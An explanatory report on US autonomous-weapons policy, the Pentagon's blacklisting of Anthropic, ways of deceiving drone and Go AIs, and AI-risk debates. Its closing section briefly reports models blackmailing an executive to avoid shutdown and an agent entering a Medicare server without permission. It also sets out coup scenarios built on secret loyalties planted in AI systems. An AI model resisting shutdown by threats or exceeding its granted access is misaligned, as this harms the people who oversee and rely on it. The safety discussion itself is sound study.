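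Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this before launch by choosing the weapon, the area, the time limit and the types of target. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the US government explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible and that the standard did not require manual control of the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version missed an opportunity to clarify the phrase. Some flexibility makes sense because weapons differ so much, but it also makes the standard hard to violate, since almost any commander who set a time limit and a target list could claim to have used judgment.

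The drone must then pass tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that it will work against an adapting enemy and finish its attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request the operator's input, and a drone without a radio link could only break off. Operators also need clear feedback on its status and a clear way to switch its functions on and off. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so officials decide how often the drone may attack the wrong truck.

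Because the drone is autonomous, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The drone needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings come to differ substantially from those the officials reviewed. For example, if they had approved it only for attacks on military depots, using it over a large town would require a new review.

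The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review, but they must still go through testing and follow the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules.

| Weapon | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that chooses a truck from a list of object types | Autonomous | Twice |
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot has locked | Semi-autonomous | None |
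| Phalanx on a crewed ship, with a sailor who can stop it | Supervised defence against objects | None |
| Gun that guards a base and chooses which people to shoot | Autonomous, because the exemption for defence covers only objects | Twice |
| Device that jams enemy radars it selects itself | Non-lethal force against objects, without physical impact | None |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | None |

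The directive also excludes cyber operations and anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only proposes targets, as Maven did in the Iran war, may therefore fall outside the directive, even if people approve almost every target it suggests.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) gives a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, but does not require it to tell the public.

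Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pentagon head Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' use of judgment. Troops have good reason to want slow testing, since they are often closest to a weapon when it fails.

Experts also disagree about the definitions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating them instead of starting again. The Pentagon classifies a weapon by whether an operator selects its targets and, if not, whether an operator can override it. Public debate usually concerns whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The two schemes only partly match. If a pilot locks a drone onto a truck and then loses the radio link, the Pentagon still classifies the drone as semi-autonomous, although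 nobody can stop it.

A small change to these definitions could matter more than a change to the standard of human judgment. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. If "the trucks in this valley" counted as such a group under a new version, the truck-hunting drone would become semi-autonomous and skip both senior reviews, even though its software had not changed.

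Congress could prevent some changes by putting parts of the directive into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a draft of the annual defence act would do this for some of the testing rules. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with lawmakers. The draft also requires human judgment but doesn't specify what that involves.

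### Orders to adopt AI faster

The rewrite is part of a wider push. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause permitting "any lawful use". In June, NSPM-11 went further by directing the government to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

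On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes as the military's 12th combatant command. These are the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a particular kind of operation. An internal memo of 30 November set the deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

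- by 31 December 2026, consult Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and about other powers that normally belong to the armed services;
- by 7 January 2027, send Trump the name of a proposed commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can begin work with part of its planned strength.

Creating the command requires legislation. If Congress doesn't pass it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. That might get staff working together under one general, but it would not give the command powers that only Congress can grant.

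The command's mission extends beyond autonomous weapons, despite its name. The memo describes that mission as building "unmanned capabilities" quickly and cheaply, and these include many remotely controlled machines. Creating the command would not exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09, but a headquarters responsible for buying drones quickly would have a strong reason to want shorter reviews.

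### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a public fight with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed offensive hacking. But it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this prohibition and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

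In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic held that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

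Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

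Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract wording.

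Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In the California case, Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

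The evidence on sabotage was particularly weak. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it kept talking to Anthropic about the Mythos model. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

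The Pentagon did not treat the dispute as over. Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His claim had a legal basis because the second designation, under a 2018 law on government purchasing, was before a federal appeals court in Washington.

That court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the "active military conflict" with Iran. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same two judges ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, and Judge Karen LeCraft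 Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

Unpredictability is a problem in military software, but it doesn't distinguish Claude from its competitors. The remaining reason for excluding Claude is distrust of the company, and a government can distrust almost any supplier that argues with it. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

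On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Lin's judgment removes the wider measures unless a higher court reverses it, but the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

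### Should a supplier or an elected government set the limits?

The government's side has a strong democratic argument, because voters can replace a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. If suppliers could decide which lawful operations to support, another company with different politics might refuse to help with missile defence. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

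According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. This raises a practical objection, since officers can't plan an operation around a phone call that may go unanswered. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the company had never tried to stop a particular operation.

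The supplier's best argument is that it knows where its product fails. A crane manufacturer can set a maximum load without claiming authority over the building site. Amodei similarly presented the limits as the result of understanding "how these particular models behave". This is convincing for autonomous weapons because it is a factual claim that tests can check and that Anthropic could withdraw if Claude became reliable enough. It is less convincing for surveillance because, although Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more than its user intended, it also made the political judgment that such surveillance threatens democratic values even when it works.

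An "any lawful use" clause also provides less democratic control than it seems to. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, so in practice the clause leaves most decisions about these weapons to the executive unless Congress passes more specific rules.

There is little disagreement on some points. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. It is harder to decide what the government may do to a company that declines. Refusing to install Claude on military networks is much easier to defend than banning a company that makes army boots from using Claude for payroll.

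Anthropic's refusal would not have prevented autonomous weapons, because the small detectors on attack drones don't need Claude. The company's limit matters mainly for systems like Scout AI's, which rely on a general language model.

### What other AI companies accepted

Huamani (2026) notes in *Judge* that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI then published part of the agreement, which allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes but does not let the models direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept the models on its own cloud service, with its safety software and staff involved.

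Anthropic wanted to rule out a type of weapon, whereas OpenAI's contract wording mostly relies on existing rules. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, an autonomous weapon could pass the directive's reviews and comply with the contract. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so later loosening the directive would not loosen the contract. The cloud requirement may be the stronger limit, because a drone without a radio link can't reach a model in a data centre, but the requirement would not stop a model from assigning targets before launch.

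In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral, and Anthropic's own limits were also difficult to enforce. OpenAI would at least be able to see some of how the Pentagon used its models.

Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" in February without keeping similar exceptions. Google reportedly agreed to any lawful government purpose in the spring. Google's contract reportedly includes a statement that its AI is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no veto over lawful operations. Neither contract is public in full, so it isn't clear whether Google could do anything if the Pentagon's idea of appropriate oversight differed from its own.

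### How other countries' policies compare

According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, Australia's military partners use three different formulas for human involvement. Formulas vary more widely among other countries. Few governments publish anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09.

| Country | Stated policy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate human judgment, with reviews for most autonomous weapons | What counts as appropriate |
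| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that selects and attacks targets | Whether involvement before launch is enough |
| China | In 2018, support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them | Most real weapons, because of a narrow definition |
| Russia | Humans keep control, in a form each state chooses | Almost everything |
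| Ukraine | No fully autonomous operation, and a person verifies the target | How tests of autonomous targeting in Crimea fit the rule |
| Israel | People make targeting decisions, under existing law | How much checking a decision requires |

The British government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, which sounds stricter than the American position. But its 2022 policy also rejects requiring the same level of human control for every weapon, so Britain could use something like the Phalanx without breaking its promise. It could perhaps also use a drone that finds and attacks trucks in an empty area, if a commander's choice of area and targets counted as enough human involvement.

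China's position applies only to a narrow class of weapons, though it sounds like the strictest of all. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the Chinese government listed five characteristics that define these weapons. They had to be lethal, operate without any human involvement throughout the mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The Russian V2U drones captured in late 2025 could not be called back, which fits one of the harder conditions. But people program their routes and target lists, and nobody has shown that they learn during a flight, so a country could follow China's definition and still use them.

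## How people deceive, jam and disable armed machines

A soldier with an enemy drone overhead has to break some link in the chain from sensor to ammunition, since treaties and directives are little help in that situation. Each link has its own weaknesses.

| Counter | Link it attacks | Effect | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke or camouflage | Sensor, recognition | The camera gets no usable picture, or no outline that matches a target | A heat camera shows what the cover hides |
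| Decoy | Recognition | The drone attacks a wooden gun | The attacker notices that real guns move and get hot |
| Radio jamming | Command link | The pilot's orders don't arrive | The drone steers itself or trails an optical fibre |
| False satellite signals | Sensor, for navigation | The drone miscalculates its position | The drone navigates by pictures of the ground |
| Net | Actuator | The rotors tangle | An earlier explosion has torn a hole |
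| Gunfire | Whatever the bullet hits | The drone falls or breaks | Too many drones arrive at once |
| Staying under cover | Energy | The battery runs out | The drone lands beside the road and waits |

A net stops a drone equally well however good its recognition software is, but how well camouflage and decoys work depends on whether a person or a program analyzes the image.

### Jamming, decoys and nets in Ukraine

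A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, so that the drone's receiver can't pick out the pilot's commands. The defender usually has an advantage because the jammer is closer to the drone than the pilot is, and a radio signal weakens with the square of distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer is 20 times closer. With transmitters of equal power, the noise reaches the drone 20², or 400, times as strong as the commands.

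False satellite signals make a drone miscalculate its position, whereas jamming blocks the real signals. The drone's receiver calculates its position using signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away, which are very weak by the time they arrive. A transmitter on the ground can imitate these signals and shift the calculated position, so the drone flies off course without its software detecting an error. Ukraine has diverted many Shahed drones this way, some of them into Belarus.

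On 9 July 2025, Russia launched 728 attack drones and decoys in one night. Ukraine's air force said it shot down 296 and that another 415, or 57% of the launch, vanished from radar or failed because of electronic interference. It is unclear how many armed drones jamming stopped, because the launch included an unknown number of cheap decoys, which Russia sends to use up Ukrainian ammunition, and some of these may have run out of fuel. The air force was also reporting on its own performance.

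Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60% to 80% of the small drones Ukraine's pilots steer through video goggles failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a foreign volunteer who flew such drones, reported in 2025 that, by his own count, 43% of his team's flights hit the intended target. The share fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions called off beforehand because of weather, faults or interference. Neither source's figures separate jamming from other causes of failure.

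Both sides keep adjusting. An array of n antennas can cancel interference from particular directions, but from at most n − 1 sources. Shaheds once carried arrays of four antennas, but by 2025 Ukrainian specialists were finding arrays of 16, which in principle could cancel 15 jammers at once. Jammers have also caught up with weapons. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% six weeks later.

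Decoys can be very cheap. The BBC reported in July 2025 on wooden copies of the M777 howitzer that Ukrainian volunteers made for $500 to $600 each. One of them, nicknamed Tolya, had survived at least 14 attacks by Lancet drones in over a year, with soldiers repairing it with tape and screws. At around $50,000 per Lancet, Russia spent about $700,000 attacking it. Tolya was presumably more successful than most decoys, since failures are less likely to be reported. The Lancet's operators normally choose the target, so a decoy like this deceives people as well as software.

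Nets are the crudest of these methods. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both hang them over roads near the front, and by late 2025 a charity in Brittany had sent Ukraine 280 kilometres of old fishing net. Their effect is perhaps the hardest to measure, since neither army appears to publish how many drones its nets stop. Pilots look for gaps, or use one drone to blow a hole for the next, so nets need constant repair.

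### Autonomy as an answer to jamming

A drone that steers itself can still reach its target when jammed. CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The gain may be smaller for skilled crews. Jajcay's team was already hitting with 43% of its flights, but even it would nearly double its hits.

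This creates a strong incentive to let software choose the target as well. McAuliffe worries that such incentives will displace human decisions about proportionate force and civilians.

Autonomy also changes which tricks work. When a machine doesn't need a radio link, jamming the link won't stop it, and the defender's best remaining option is often to fool its target recognition. A pilot may get suspicious of a decoy howitzer that has stood in the same place for a month without firing, but a detector that compares single frames with its training data doesn't register how long the howitzer has been there.

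### Why a detector misses what its training left out

An image detector learns from pictures in which people have marked the targets. Training adjusts its millions of numbers until those targets get high scores and the background gets low ones. The detector therefore learns whatever set the targets apart in those pictures, which may not be what makes something a tank or a person.

A drastically simplified detector might add 0.4 points for an upright outline, 0.3 for swinging legs and 0.2 for a head above shoulders, and report a person at 0.5 or more. A walking soldier would score 0.9. A soldier turning somersaults might score 0.2, and one hidden under a cardboard box would score 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would detect the somersaulting soldier, but it would also cause more false alarms and still miss the soldier under the box. Real detectors have no such list of features that their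 developers could check for gaps.

The Russian air force has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on it. Few people would have that difficulty. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit Russian airfields while pilots watched the video, and footage showed tyres on some of the aircraft.

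### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes the best-known test of such tricks. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from the book and an interview with Scharre. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to alert a squad when people approached it in a city. A squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers set up a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot without being detected.

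According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, which quotes the book, the sensor stood in the middle of a roundabout. Eight Marines tried to approach it, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling. Another stripped branches from a fir tree and walked behind them.

That all eight Marines got through suggests the system was poor at detecting such approaches. If it had detected 30% of them, and each Marine had been a separate attempt, all eight would have got through only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). But at least four of the Marines worked in pairs, so there were fewer than eight separate attempts. The story also comes from a single DARPA official, Phil Root, who told it to Scharre. The retellings don't include a detection rate for people walking normally, so they don't show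 whether the tricks were necessary.

The conditions favoured the Marines. They knew where the sensor was and what it had learned from, nobody shot at them, and the engineers did not update the software between attempts. The system had also trained on only six days of one squad walking about, which is very little data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't indicate what AI could do in 2023. Detectors have had more than three years to improve since then, so a modern system might well recognise a somersaulting Marine.

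His broader argument is harder to dismiss. He said of war that "people will always have the ability to evolve," meaning that an enemy can keep looking for tricks the training data doesn't cover. Developers could add somersaults and boxes to that data, but the next squad could try something else. Researchers have used a board game to test whether a much stronger program would still have such gaps.

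### The blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human champion.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could check how KataGo would respond to any position but could not see its inner workings. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule to block this, a new version exploited a deeper flaw. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

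The attacker used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the attacker was bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it in both of their games, according to *Human games*, the team's collection of game records.

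People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a bot that ran a custom version of KataGo and was the strongest then available on its Go server. He also won 6 of 9 against another program, Leela Zero. He beat the KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top human player would almost never lose.

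Pelrine relied on a program as well as his own cunning. The program found the weakness by playing KataGo over and over, and he learned to copy its moves. The military equivalent would be to capture a drone, run its software on a computer, search for pictures that fool it, and teach soldiers to use them.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then retrained the attacker, which raised its win rate against one defended version from 0% to 92% using 8% as much computing power as the defence. The rates in the table depend partly on how many positions the defending program examined before each move. The second figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of this work.

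| Defending program | Defence | Positions examined | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newer attacks added to training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own version of KataGo | Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
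| New program | A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences clearly helped. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo against them. But learning to block a ring of one shape did not reliably protect KataGo against rings of other shapes, although the shapes look much alike to a person and the same advice would protect a human player from all of them. The team also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

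Copying the newer attacks by hand was sometimes hard. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version with one of them, though another worked on his third attempt, against a stronger setting. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited the attacks on KataGo as an example of flaws in programs trained this way.

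Someone who tries a trick in a game of Go and fails loses an evening, but a soldier who tries one on an armed drone may not get a second attempt.

### When machines outplay people

Almost anyone who plays KataGo without knowing the trick will lose. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre says that programs win at strategy games by coordinating attacks from several directions, and that human opponents describe feeling under constant pressure. Combat has lulls because people need to rest, but machines don't.

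An early military example was DARPA's AlphaDogfight contest in August 2020. A program by Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other companies' programs and then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the program won 5–0. Scharre gives the score as 15–0 in an interview with Science Focus, but DARPA ran the contest, so its figure is more reliable. Scharre also says the program fired with a split-second precision that people can't match.

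Aviation Today (2020) reported that the program had perfect information about both aircraft. No pilot gets that in a real fight. Perfect information also meant the human could not hide, jam a sensor or use a decoy, so the contest tested flying and shooting but not deception. In 2023, software flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one in the air, with safety pilots on board, but the US Air Force did not say which side won.

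In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their autonomous drone had won 15 of 25 real-world races against three champion pilots. A drone's performance can depend heavily on its surroundings. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in an arena fitted with tracking equipment, but without that equipment it was only competitive with a champion.

At a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers allowed no outside tracking. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The drones flew two laps of an indoor course with 11 gates, each with a 1.5-metre-wide opening. The Dutch drone had one forward-facing camera and motion sensors, and a small neural network sent its motors 500 commands a second. It reached 100 kilometres an hour and beat three former world champions, according to 张 (2026), in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*,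 a Chinese newspaper report. But in a race among four autonomous drones, it came third because it had no way to avoid collisions.

A person won the next final, in January 2026. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone built by TII, an Abu Dhabi research institute. Kim often let the faster drone take the lead, flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. The score was 4–4 when the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. One of its developers said that the drone, unlike Kim, couldn't recover from a crash, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from a nearby drone could disrupt its sensors.

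Kim won by a single heat, so the result shows that the two sides were close, not that people are better. But he won by finding a weakness and waiting for it to appear. The races are weak evidence of how such drones would cope with an enemy, because the gates stay in place and nobody disguises them. An enemy could use decoys, and speed would not help a drone with poor recognition tell them from real targets.

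### How fast each side adapts

If people can usually find a new trick and developers can usually block it, the outcome depends on how long each takes. Suppose an army launches 100 drones a day. A new decoy diverts 60 of them daily until a software update arrives, and 10 daily afterwards. If the update takes 14 days, the decoy diverts this many drones over 30 days:

14 × 60 + 16 × 10 = 1,000

If the update takes two days, the decoy diverts 2 × 60 + 28 × 10 = 400 of the attacker's drones. For an update that takes T days, the number is 300 + 50T, so each extra day diverts another 50.

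Suppose the defenders instead introduce a new decoy design every ten days, each as good as the first, and each of the attacker's updates works only against the design it was made for. An attacker who needs two days per update loses 200 drones to decoys in each ten-day period, or 600 in 30 days. An attacker who needs 14 days loses 1,800 in the same 30 days, because each design is out of use before the update for it arrives. The faster attacker still loses far fewer drones, but the new designs raise its losses by half compared with a single decoy.

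The numbers are invented, but the delay is realistic because somebody has to notice that the drones are hitting wooden guns, collect pictures of them, retrain the detector, check that it still recognises real guns, and load the new version onto drones at the front. Scharre argues that armies already at war adopt new technology more easily because they get real feedback on what works.

An autonomous drone with no radio link can keep attacking despite jamming, but its developers may take longer to correct its mistakes. It can't send back a picture of what it is about to hit, so they have to learn from other drones, satellites or intercepted messages that it fell for a decoy. Defenders can examine the wreck, and in at least one case Ukrainian investigators found readable code in a Russian drone's computer.

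Even a very good decoy lets many drones through. In the example, 40 a day get past it at first, and 90 a day after the update.

### When cunning works

People have the best chance against a machine when they can watch what it does, survive their first encounter with it, and have time to learn before the next. The Marines had all three. Pelrine had records of hundreds of games and could lose as often as he liked. Tolya's crew could watch where the Lancets struck, repair the gun and put it back.

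The three people who died near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had none of these advantages. They weren't the drone's target, so they could not have tricked its recognition software. Physical protection such as nets and walls matters most for people in their position, because it works even if they don't understand what is attacking them.

An army can learn from an encounter that killed its soldiers if somebody saw what happened or recovered the wreckage. Cunning therefore works much better for organised forces in a long war than for a civilian or a lone guard. An attacker also has a reason to keep new software secret and then use it in many places on the same day, before anyone can study it.

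## Are human adversaries still the main threat?

So far, people facing armed machines have mostly been fighting the cunning people who use them. For example, a Russian crew chooses the area that a V2U drone searches, and when Ukrainians learn to fool the drone, Russian developers look for a way round the trick.

Researchers disagree about whether human adversaries will remain the main threat. Some expect they will, whether as states, criminals or terrorists, because AI has only the aims, weapons and access that people give it. Others worry about small groups whose armed machines never refuse an order, about AI systems with aims of their own, or about hasty errors that involve no enemy. These concerns are compatible. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in the journal *Science*, lists both malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control.

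### People supply the aims, weapons and access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people decide how much power to give a system, however intelligent it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to try an AI on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so dangerous behaviour should show up while the stakes are low. They take misuse seriously but doubt that training models to refuse will prevent it, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They put more faith in defences that act later, such as email filters.

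Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that AI would want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate. AI didn't evolve that way, so they argued it would have such a drive only if somebody built it in.

The history of armed machines fits the view that human adversaries are still the main threat. In every known killing by an armed drone or robot, people built the machine, armed it and sent it out. Hacking has followed a similar pattern. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

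An older article, *AI Goes Rogue*, reached the same conclusion: "for now the danger is rogue humans". It reassured readers that they had plenty of time, because experts' guesses for when human-level AI would arrive ranged from 10 to nearly 200 years away. Few people would give such a relaxed estimate today.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun that a robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. LeCun answered in a 2019 online debate that only a badly designed robot would behave like this, and that engineers would correct it. The blackmail experiments gave Russell's argument some support, because models threatened an executive who planned to shut them down, but the researchers had left the models few other options.

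The claim about access has also weakened, because OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare server without permission. The claim about weapons still holds, because there is no public case of an AI agent taking over an armed machine by itself.

### Coups with machines that obey every order

Someone who wants to seize a country by force needs thousands of helpers, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners attempting a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and soldiers later killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

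Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. An insider at an AI company might instead plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, which would be hard to find because the system would behave normally until the decisive moment. If AI systems then designed their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping to itself the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design.

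Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. All 20 will obey about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If machines reduce the number of commanders needed to three, all three will obey about 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real officers watch what their colleagues do before deciding. Xu's case also shows that one refusal may not be enough. But when a plot needs fewer people, fewer people have the chance to stop it by refusing.

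Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a powerful AI directing swarms of millions of armed drones, with so few people in charge that they would not need anyone else's cooperation. Amodei worries most about authoritarian governments, but he also names AI companies, including his own, as a danger.

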